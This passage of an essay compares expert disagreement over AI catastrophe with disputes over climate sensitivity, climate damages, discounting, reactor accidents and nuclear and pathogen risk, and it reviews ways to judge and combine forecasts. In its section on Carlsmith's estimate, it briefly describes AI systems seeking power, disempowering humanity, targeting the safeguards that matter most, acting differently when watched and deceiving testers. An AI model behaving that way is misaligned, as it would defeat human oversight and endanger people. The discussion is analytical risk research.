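The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts any disagreement about their relative chances as disagreement about economics. This probably accounts for no more than one or two per cent of the total variance, because the scenarios' median growth forecasts are only 0.6 points apart. A bigger problem is that people can have very different AI capabilities in mind when they imagine "rapid" progress. Someone who expects AI far beyond the scenario's description might forecast much faster growth for that reason, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics too.

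Karger and colleagues conclude that individual forecasters' uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement among them. That is true of forecasts of economic growth, but less so of long-run forecasts of labor force participation. For participation in 2050, disagreement made up 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts and 62% in AI experts' forecasts.

Applied to AI catastrophe, the same method gives a surprising result. Take equal numbers of people at 0.12% and 20%, the medians of the two sides in the 2023 study. For an event that either happens or doesn't,

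total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

where the first term is individual uncertainty and the second is disagreement. The total is 0.0905, of which disagreement contributes 0.0099, or 11%. That is a smaller share than for economists' growth forecasts, even though the odds differ by a factor of 208. The worried person at 20% is very uncertain, and that uncertainty dominates the total. Someone who compared only shares of variance would conclude, absurdly, that people disagree less about human extinction than about growth in 2030.

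A closer parallel is that the sceptics and the worried participants, like the economists, disagreed mainly about what AI would do, not about how capable it would be by 2100. In both cases, most of the disagreement about AI's effects could remain even if forecasters came to agree about its abilities.

### What economists can observe

Data can help resolve the economic part of this disagreement. The US government publishes growth and employment figures every year, so the Forecasting Research Institute can score the forecasts for 2030 and see whether economists or AI experts were closer. Researchers are already studying early effects. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it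 was not linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, which suggests that something else may have caused part of it.

These researchers can test an explanation by comparing firms and occupations that AI reached early with those it reached later, just as economists compared New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, with neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. Even with such comparisons, economists needed decades to narrow the range of estimates of the minimum wage's effects. An existential catastrophe would leave no unaffected country for comparison and no later cases to study. Researchers can run experiments on how AI systems behave, but they have no repeated outcomes from which to estimate how often that behaviour would end in catastrophe.

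## How disagreement over climate and nuclear risk compares

Climate change and nuclear accidents are closer parallels to AI catastrophe than most questions in economics are, because their worst outcomes are rare or decades away. Climate scientists have narrowed one of their longest-running disputes even though they cannot run a controlled experiment on the whole Earth.

### A range that lasted for forty years

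Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, working for the US National Research Council, estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. This range came largely from the first two global climate models, which gave about 2°C and 4°C (Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020). In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same range. The only visible progress was that the IPCC now judged the true value to have at least a two-in-three chance of being in that range.

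The IPCC raised the lower end of its range for climate sensitivity to 2°C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5°C in 2013 because new studies of recent warming pointed to lower values than other evidence did. By 2021 these kinds of evidence mostly agreed. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's next assessment, give a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as Charney's. They are virtually certain that climate sensitivity is above 1.5°C.

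The physics behind the estimate is simple to write down:

climate sensitivity = F / λ.

F is the extra energy that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 3.9 watts per square metre. λ is how much more energy the planet sends back to space for each degree it warms. Scientists know F fairly well, but λ depends on feedbacks, above all on how clouds change as the air warms. They have several ways to estimate it:

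- **Physical processes.** Satellites and detailed simulations show how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming. Since 2013 this work has cut the uncertainty about clouds by about half.
- **Measured warming.** Temperatures since the nineteenth century rule out very low values. They can't rule out high ones, because the regional pattern of recent warming may have held the total down for now.
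- **Past climates.** During the last ice age the Earth cooled by less than it would have if the sensitivity were far above 4.5°C.

No single method is enough to estimate climate sensitivity precisely. Evidence from physical processes alone puts λ between 0.51 and 1.81 with 90% probability, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 2.2 to 7.7°C. But errors in satellite data have little to do with errors in reading ice-age sediments, so the likelihoods from different methods can be multiplied. If each of three independent methods gives a result five times as probable at 3°C as at 1.5°C, together they favour 3°C by a factor of 125. In 2020, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined the three methods this way in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* and found a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. Changing their assumptions widened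 that range to 2.3 to 4.5°C at most.

The progress came even though the newest climate models disagreed with each other more than the previous generation had. The IPCC stopped using the spread of their results as direct evidence. Some dispute remains. Hansen, Sato and Simons (2023) argue from past climates for 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, in *Global warming in the pipeline*. Their central estimate is still only 1.6 times the IPCC's.

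Climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, affects ice ages, thermometer records and satellite readings, so scientists can estimate it separately from each. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on decisions people have yet to make, so it isn't a fixed physical quantity. Researchers might still use several independent methods on narrower questions, such as how often a given way of training AI produces a system that hides its goals.

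### What climate scientists said in private

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published the results of long individual interviews with 16 leading US climate scientists. Fifteen gave broad, overlapping ranges for climate sensitivity, mostly centred on 2 or 3°C. The other gave about 0.3°C and was more confident than anyone else. The majority was right on this question, but nobody could have known that just from how many experts agreed. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that one outlier may be correct and everybody else wrong.

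Morgan and Keith also asked how 15 years of well-funded research would change each scientist's uncertainty. Each scientist gave a chance of between about 8% and 40% that their uncertainty would grow by more than a quarter. This is reasonable, because research may uncover a process that nobody had included. Eighteen years later, the official range was as wide as before. A long period without convergence in AI forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that research is failing.

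Even these interviews may have made the scientists look more certain than they were. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* describes a later experiment in which some climate scientists made choices about bets on climate sensitivity that no single set of probabilities could explain. Scientists have studied climate sensitivity for decades, so a single figure for P(doom) probably leaves out even more of an expert's uncertainty.

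### Natural scientists against economists

The disagreement about what warming would cost was much wider. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 natural scientists, economists and other specialists about the economic effects of global warming. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, print the answers of the 18 who gave figures. These are the averages of their middle estimates, as a share of world output lost:

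| Group | 3°C of warming by 2090 | 6°C of warming by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

For 3°C of warming, the natural scientists expected almost nine times the loss that the mainstream economists did. However, the natural scientists' averages all match the answers of just two respondents, one expecting a loss of 21% and the other 5%. The environmental economists' figures match three people, two expecting losses below 2% and one a loss above 16%. The survey is good evidence that a few well-informed people disagreed enormously, but we can't infer much from it about their professions.

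At least some of the respondents were also much too sure of themselves. The most worried one saw only a 10% chance that 3°C of warming would cost less than a tenth of world output, while 15 of the other 17 put the chance at 90% or more.

Some of the gap came from differences in what people counted as a loss. Those who expected large damage tended to place more of it outside the national accounts, in things such as the loss of species. The rest came from disagreement about how well economies adapt and how likely the climate is to change abruptly. Neither profession had studied every step from emissions to lost income.

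The eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament is similar. In both disputes, the people who study the hazard were more worried than people whose work had taught them how often societies cope, if imperfectly. But Nordhaus's economists were experts on the economy, which climate change would damage, whereas superforecasters are generalists.

Economists who study climate change have since become more worried. In 2015 New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. The respondents expected 3°C of warming to cost roughly 10% of output, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. A larger survey of 738 such economists, *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, found more concern than five years earlier. Because the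 later surveys covered only economists who work on climate, the 10% estimate is more comparable to the 6.6% that environmental economists averaged in 1994 than to mainstream economists' 1.5%.

Economists and climate scientists still argue about the damage climate change will cause. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticises economists for assuming that the climate will pass no tipping points before 2100, although climate scientists had warned that it could pass several.

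The choice of expert makes a large difference to policy. Roughgarden and Schneider put the experts' answers into Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. With Nordhaus's damage estimate, the best carbon tax for 1995 was about $5 a ton. When they drew damage estimates at random from the range given by all 18 experts, the median tax was $23, and one draw in twenty gave more than $193.

### When part of the dispute is ethical

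Most of the damage from warming will occur in the future, so its present cost depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of later gains and losses. At 1% a year, preventing a loss of $1 million a century from now is worth $370,000 today. At 4% it is worth about $20,000, and at 7% just over $1,000.

In 2001 Martin Weitzman published a survey of 2,160 economists on the right discount rate. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. He showed that such disagreement lowers the rate that should apply to the distant future. If half of economists say 1% and half say 7%, the average present value of $1 million a century from now is about $185,000, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, not 4%. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% rate, because at 7% the $1 million is worth very little today. Weitzman therefore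 recommended about 4% for the next few years, falling to 1% for effects more than 75 years away.

Averaging makes sense if the economists are all estimating the same fact with some error. A standard formula shows why they may not be:

discount rate = δ + η × g.

Here g is a forecast of how fast people's consumption will grow, η is how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer, and δ is how much less a person's wellbeing counts simply because that person lives later. Someone who thinks all generations count equally sets δ at zero. If g is 1.6% and η is 1, that person's discount rate is 1.6%. Someone who accepts the same values of g and η but sets δ at 2% gets a rate of 3.6% and values the distant loss at only a seventh as much, a difference that better climate data would not reduce.

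In 2018 Moritz Drupp and three co-authors published a survey that asked roughly 200 experts about these parts separately. The median for δ was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Recommended discount rates ran from 0% to 10%, but 92% of the experts would have accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. They could agree on an acceptable range without agreeing on the ethics behind it. Within that range, the present value of a loss a century away is still about seven times higher at 1% than at 3%.

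This disagreement is partly ethical, but economists also disagree about growth, and some think δ should match people's observed behavior in markets. A probability of extinction involves no discount rate, so disputes about discounting can't explain the spread in P(doom), though they do affect how much people would pay to reduce the risk.

### Reactor accidents, part by part

When engineers first estimated the danger from nuclear power stations, no large commercial reactor had ever melted down. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked around this in the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, known as WASH-1400. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. The probability of a given sequence is

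P(pipe breaks) × P(cooling fails, given the break) × P(containment fails, given both),

and the total risk is the sum over all the sequences. Nobody had data on meltdowns, but engineers had plenty on pumps, valves and pipes. The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary charts allowed for errors in the probabilities of about a factor of five either way.

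The main weakness of the method is that failures can share a cause. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If one in 20 of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a fire, they fail together about one time in 1,700. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables, which disabled several safety systems at once.

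In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method used in WASH-1400 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had paid for the study, withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, so the accident supported its method, but it also cast doubt on its risk estimate.

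Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found more evidence in near misses. They reviewed reports of incidents at US reactors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated how close each had come to damaging the core. They calculated a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the estimate in WASH-1400. But US reactors have since run for roughly another 4,500 reactor-years without a core melt, when we would expect about eight at even the lower rate. Either the lessons of Three Mile Island made reactors much safer or the Oak Ridge estimate was too high, and probably both.

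Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 6,700 reactor-years, about three times the WASH-1400 rate. With so few accidents, the true rate could easily be anywhere from one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. The comparison is also loose, because WASH-1400 analysed two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. On this record, the estimate was modestly too optimistic, and Lewis was right that nobody in 1975 had grounds for such confidence in it.

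### Does the method work for AI?

Forecasters can break an AI catastrophe into steps too. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity:

| Step, given the ones before | Probability |
|---|---|
| building powerful AI that plans and acts is possible and affordable | 65% |
| people have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
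| making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| some systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| this grows until humanity has lost control for good | 40% |
| the result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. New evidence can inform some of these estimates. If the progress of the past two years has made the first two steps nearly certain, the product rises to about 10% with the other four probabilities unchanged. Researchers can also test models for deception or the ability to copy themselves, much as engineers test pumps.

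Feedback is much poorer for AI than for reactors, however. A pump of the same design fails at about the same rate from year to year, whereas companies replace their AI models every few months. The AI failures that people fear most would also share a cause, because a system able to fool one safeguard might be able to fool all of them. Unlike a fire, which damages cables regardless of their importance, an AI system might target the safeguards that matter most. People also can't assume that a capable AI system will behave the same way whether or not it is being watched, as a valve does.

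Experts can agree on the steps in a risk estimate and still disagree on the result. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report went through the same steps, but their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. For the last four steps, they had no data comparable to the records of how often valves stick, which engineers could look up when they disagreed about WASH-1400.

### Spread across the tournament's risks

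The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison, because the same people used the same method for several dangers. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports the largest gap over AI, but whether AI really comes first depends on the measure. These are the median probabilities by 2100, where a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio of odds |
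|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 101 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 4 |
| Catastrophe from natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | 0.09% | 2 |

In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI, for both extinction and catastrophe. In odds, they were much further apart on extinction from engineered pathogens, and about as far apart on nuclear war as on AI. Both comparisons in odds are shaky, because only seven specialists in biological risk completed the final survey and there were only 14 nuclear experts. A recalculation from the raw answers puts the nuclear experts' median for extinction at 3%, which would mean the groups' odds on nuclear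 extinction differed by a factor of about 42.

The groups nearly agreed on the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. Craters and layers of ash record how often such events happen, so both groups could start from roughly the same base rate. They were also usually closer on catastrophe than on extinction, because forecasting extinction also requires judging whether anyone would survive, and there is no past case to base that on.

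The range within each group is far wider than the gap between the medians. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Estimates for nuclear war also covered several orders of magnitude. Superforecasters disagreed somewhat more about AI than about nuclear war, while nuclear experts disagreed slightly more about nuclear war.

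Such ratios can exaggerate how much a disagreement matters. A forecaster who moves from one in a trillion to one in a billion raises the estimate a thousandfold, but both estimates mean, in effect, "this won't happen", and few people can tell such small probabilities apart. The gap between 1% and 30% is only a factor of about 40 in odds, but it matters far more to anyone deciding what to do.

The size of the disagreement also depends on the deadline. The median AI expert's probability of extinction was 200 times the median superforecaster's for 2030, 36 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. Extinction by 2030 would require extremely fast AI progress as well as a disaster, so forecasts for that date reflected disagreement about how fast AI would progress as well as how dangerous it would be.

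Forecasts of nuclear war also conflict in ways that are hard to defend. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill about 800 million people by 2050. In a separate study, another group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that they would kill more than 10 million by 2045, and nuclear experts gave 5%. The second event requires far fewer deaths, and the deadline being five years earlier can't explain why the superforecasters considered it less likely. Different people answered at different times, but the mismatch suggests that nuclear forecasts are not much more reliable than those for AI, even though nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years.

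The tournament didn't ask for a probability that climate change would cause extinction, so climate can't be ranked with the other risks. The tournament's forecasts show that AI is one of several dangers on which informed people differ by orders of magnitude. AI tends to be near the top, and it is unusual mainly because some well-informed people give very high probabilities, whereas hardly any specialist thinks nuclear war is more likely than not to end humanity this century.

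The table compares these disputes with two from economics. "Values" refers to the role of values in the estimate itself, since values matter to policy in every row.

| Question | Feedback | Agreed model | Values | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth to 2030 | every quarter | partly | small | middle half of economists: 2% to 3% |
| Jobs lost to a 10% higher minimum wage | many past increases | two rival models | small | middle half in the 1990s: 0% to 3% of teenage jobs |
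| Climate sensitivity | several independent records | yes | small | likely range: 2.5 to 4°C |
| Cost of 3°C of warming | slow and partial | no | moderate | 0% to 21% of output in 1994 |
| Discount rate | only for the growth forecast | formula, but not its inputs | large | 0% to 10%; most accept 1% to 3% |
| Reactor core melt | parts, near misses and a few accidents | mostly | small | early estimates: 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 220 a year |
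| Extinction from nuclear war | false alarms and crises | no | small | group medians differ by a factor of 7 or more |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents | no | small | group medians differ by a factor of about 100 |
| Extinction from AI | tests and minor incidents | no | small | group medians differ by a factor of 8 |

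## How to judge and combine expert forecasts

When one group's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is eight times another's, a reader can rely on one group or combine their estimates. Either way, the reader has to decide how much to trust each group. There are no past human extinctions to test their forecasts against, so the evidence of their accuracy has to be indirect.

### When experience makes judgment reliable

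*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to be a good guide to what happens later, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuition failed, and Klein for studies of firefighters and others whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

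Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviewers identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, Kahneman's own experience as a young army psychologist illustrates that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. He felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and went on feeling sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

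Some people who work on AI meet both conditions for part of their work. A researcher can guess whether a training run will fail, find out within days or weeks, and may repeat this hundreds of times. But nobody has practised predicting whether AI will destroy civilisation. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often have skill at some parts of their job and none at others, without noticing the difference. On this view, Turner's experience in AI safety does little to support his intuitive one-in-three estimate. A superforecaster's feeling that dramatic predictions usually fail has the same weakness, because it comes from questions that resolve within months.

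These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit reasoning. Nobody had successfully predicted a comet's return before Edmond Halley, but he correctly predicted that one would return around 1758 because he could calculate its orbit from well-tested laws. An argument about AI could be trustworthy in the same way if other people could test each step.

### What Tetlock found about political experts

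Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports on tens of thousands of forecasts he collected from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. By Harford's account, the experts barely did better than chance. They did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends, and hardly better in their own speciality than outside it. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain did not.

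Thinking style mattered more than credentials. Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big theory, were less accurate than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. The AI debate has hedgehogs on both sides. Some derive nearly everything from a theory of superintelligence, and others from the rule that new technologies always spread slowly. Tetlock's result is a reason to trust both a little less, but it holds only on average. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario relied heavily on one idea, that AI would keep improving as companies used more computing power, and it proved fairly accurate.

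Accuracy also fell as experts forecast further ahead, and by about five years they were close to chance. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and three co-authors found somewhat more encouraging results when they scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but specialists in national borders had no such advantage at predicting which borders would change. One possible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves visible traces, while a state can break up suddenly. Growth in AI's abilities resembles proliferation because outsiders can count chips and test models, but a sudden loss of control would be more like the breakup of a state.

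Karger and colleagues, who proposed the methods behind the 2022 tournament, accept that forecasts made decades ahead may be little more accurate than chance. They expect the most useful forecasters of existential risk to be people who revise short-range forecasts quickly. They also think that even one to five years of foresight would be very valuable.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

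Most people who have to form a view about AI risk can't assess the technical arguments. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) compares such a person to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows a substantial body of truths in a field and can use them to answer new questions. Knowing more than most people is not enough if most people know almost nothing. AI safety researchers easily qualify as experts on how models behave, but they may not qualify as experts on whether AI will cause human extinction, even if they know more about it than the public does.

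Alvin Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers a very similar list. Credentials are the least useful of these for AI risk, because Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk even though they share the field's highest award.

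An outsider who judges experts by their arguments may be able to see who answers objections and who avoids them. But this method also rewards skill in debate, which may have helped Soares at Harvard.

Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence when they rely on each other. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent endorsements then favour the claim by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to one. If nine of the experts just follow the first, the ten together favour it by only two to one. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed the July statement work for a handful of firms and read much of the same research, so their signatures amount to far fewer than 1,171 independent endorsements. Superforecasters also share habits of thought, and in tournaments they read each other's reasons.

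**Interests.** Everyone in this debate has interests that could influence what they say. Field's interviewees described pressures on companies and academics. Many safety researchers also depend on funders who already consider the risk large, and warnings that lead to regulation could cost AI companies money. People who write popular books about extinction can sell more copies if the danger sounds large. A statement is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Neither sincerity nor a financial interest determines whether a person is right.

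Goldman considers track records especially useful because a layperson can check some of them. For example, anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, though few can follow the calculation behind it. People who forecast AI's progress have such records. But in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no link to their estimates of long-run risk, so those records are little help in judging which side is right about catastrophe.

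*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It argues that a layperson shouldn't expect to reach a better justified judgment by trying to pick the more reliable expert. This seems right for AI catastrophe. Goldman's tests can rule out people who know nothing about the subject or never answer objections, but several well-informed people with very different estimates will pass them.

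### Why a good record cannot settle a 1% risk

Even a perfect record of past forecasts would say little about very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. When an event does not happen, the first had given that outcome 99% and the second 99.9%, so the result favours the second only very slightly. After *n* independent questions on which nothing happens,

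likelihood ratio = (0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ.

The ratio reaches 20 to 1 only after about 330 questions. If one of the events had happened, the ratio would be about 2 to 1, because the first forecaster had given that event ten times the probability the second had. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% in the same way takes about 3,300 questions.

The gap between 0.12% and 20% is much easier to test, and 14 independent questions on which the event didn't happen would be enough. But we don't have even 14 such questions about extinction. Counting each year without a catastrophe as a separate trial doesn't solve this, because the years aren't independent and even very worried people may not expect a catastrophe in the early ones.

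The Brier score, which is the usual measure, also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% worsens their expected score by only 0.00008, or less than 1%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, the same error increases the expected penalty by about a quarter. Karger and colleagues list the choice of scoring rule among the main problems in designing a tournament on existential risk.

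Good calibration overall can also hide errors on the questions people care about most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some high-stakes areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. If 1% of questions concern disasters, forecasters could get all of them badly wrong with almost no effect on their overall record.

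### Substitutes for a known answer

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge forecasts that they cannot score. Karger and colleagues suggest using groups of early-warning questions that will resolve soon. Each question should be closely related to the long-run outcome but largely unrelated to the other questions, so that it provides new information. In 2015, experts named three such early-warning signs for a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by 2040.

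The weakness of this method is that somebody has to judge how closely each sign is related to the outcome, and nobody can score that judgment until the outcome is known. Two people might predict equally well how often AI models will deceive their testers in 2028 and still draw opposite conclusions about whether AI will escape human control.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Organisers choose people with excellent records, divide them at random into two teams, and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores within days, even for an event decades away. In theory, the best way to predict what a careful group will conclude is to study the question carefully yourself. Karger and colleagues report that, in the short run, people who score well on this measure also tend to make accurate forecasts.

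Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared mistake. If you have good reasons to put a risk at 10% but expect the other team to say 1%, you will get the best score by answering 1%, and the result will not reflect your reasons. If everyone on both teams answers 1%, they will all get perfect scores whatever the true risk is. Karger and colleagues know of this danger and design the rules to discourage collusion and lazy guessing. They also want to rely on these scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes. Nobody can yet test whether the scores predict real outcomes for AI catastrophe.

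Coherence checks look for contradictions within one person's forecasts. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. Together these imply at least a 3% risk of catastrophe by 2035, so if they put that overall risk at 1%, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. An organiser could also ask people for the same risk as a percentage and, on another day, as "1 in X", since that change of wording once lowered a group's answers by a factor of nearly a million. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found in 2013 that a group's combined forecast was more accurate when people with coherent answers were given more weight.

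The check is cheap and catches real errors, but a careful person at 0.12% and a careful person at 20% can both pass it.

### Cooke's method, step by step

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by testing them first on questions with known answers. Volcanologists have used it to assess the eruption on Montserrat, and climate researchers have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets could raise the sea. It works like this:

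1. The organisers write perhaps 10 to 20 test questions from the experts' own field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
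3. These three values create four intervals. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the high value.
4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck.
5. The informativeness score is higher the narrower an expert's ranges are. Without it, someone could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges.
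6. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually give a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration is below a chosen limit.
7. They then ask the questions they really care about and take a weighted average of the experts' answers.

To calculate the score in step 4, let *s* be the share of true answers in each interval and *p* the share expected there. For *N* questions, the organisers work out

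2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

and compare it with the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability of a mismatch that large. Here are three imaginary experts, each tested on 20 questions, before the organisers apply any limit:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 45% |
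| precise | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 2 | 55% |
| overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3 | 0.02% |

The precise expert gets the most weight despite slightly worse calibration, because their ranges are much narrower. The overconfident expert gets almost none, because half of the true answers fell outside their 90% ranges. In most of the 33 studies that Abigail Colson and Cooke examined in 2017, forecasts combined with weights of this kind predicted the answers to held-back test questions better than equally weighted forecasts did.

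The method depends on whether skill at the test questions carries over to the real ones. For a volcano, the organisers can ask about past eruptions. For AI catastrophe, they would have to choose another subject, and that choice could determine whose views count. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI benchmarks and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Test questions about benchmarks would therefore give more weight to the experts, who were more worried, and raise the combined estimate of risk, while questions about climate technology would lower it. Benchmarks are more relevant, but they measure what AI can do, not whether it will turn against people. A test based on 5% and 95% limits also can't show whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

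### Combining 0.12% and 20%

The median sceptic in the 2023 persuasion study gave an existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, is

√(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173,

which is a probability of about 1.7%. The two methods use the same pair of forecasts and produce answers that differ by a factor of six.

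The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the two people has the right model and you have no idea which. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns you draw from, one with 20% black balls and the other with 0.12%. Your chance of drawing a black ball is about 10%. The result depends almost entirely on the higher number. The least worried sceptic in the study began at one in a billion, and averaging that with 20% still gives about 10%.

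The geometric mean of odds fits a different situation, in which both people are measuring the same thing and their errors multiply or divide the odds. It can be very sensitive to a low forecast. With one in a billion in place of 0.12%, the combined probability falls from 1.7% to 0.0016%, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes it zero, regardless of the other forecasts. The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves has a serious flaw, which is that the results for catastrophe and no catastrophe don't add up to 100%. With the original forecasts, it gives about 1.5% for catastrophe and 89% for no catastrophe.

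The rules also differ in how new evidence changes the combined forecast. Suppose both people consider an observation 20 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Seeing it moves the sceptic to 2.3% and the worried person to 83%. The geometric mean of odds rises to 26% whether you combine the forecasts before or after updating. The order matters with the arithmetic mean. Updating the 10% average gives 69%, while averaging the two updated forecasts gives 43%. If you chose the arithmetic mean because you thought one of the two models was right, 69% is the consistent answer. The worried person had considered the observation more likely, so seeing it should increase your trust in that person's model, and equal weights are no longer appropriate.

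Neither mean can be higher than the highest forecast, though sometimes the combined forecast should be. If two people start at 50% and each moves to 70% because of independent evidence, someone who knows both pieces should be at about 84%. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that moving the average of log odds further from 50% improved accuracy on geopolitical questions. This adjustment is less justified for AI risk, because the people who disagree have read most of the same arguments.

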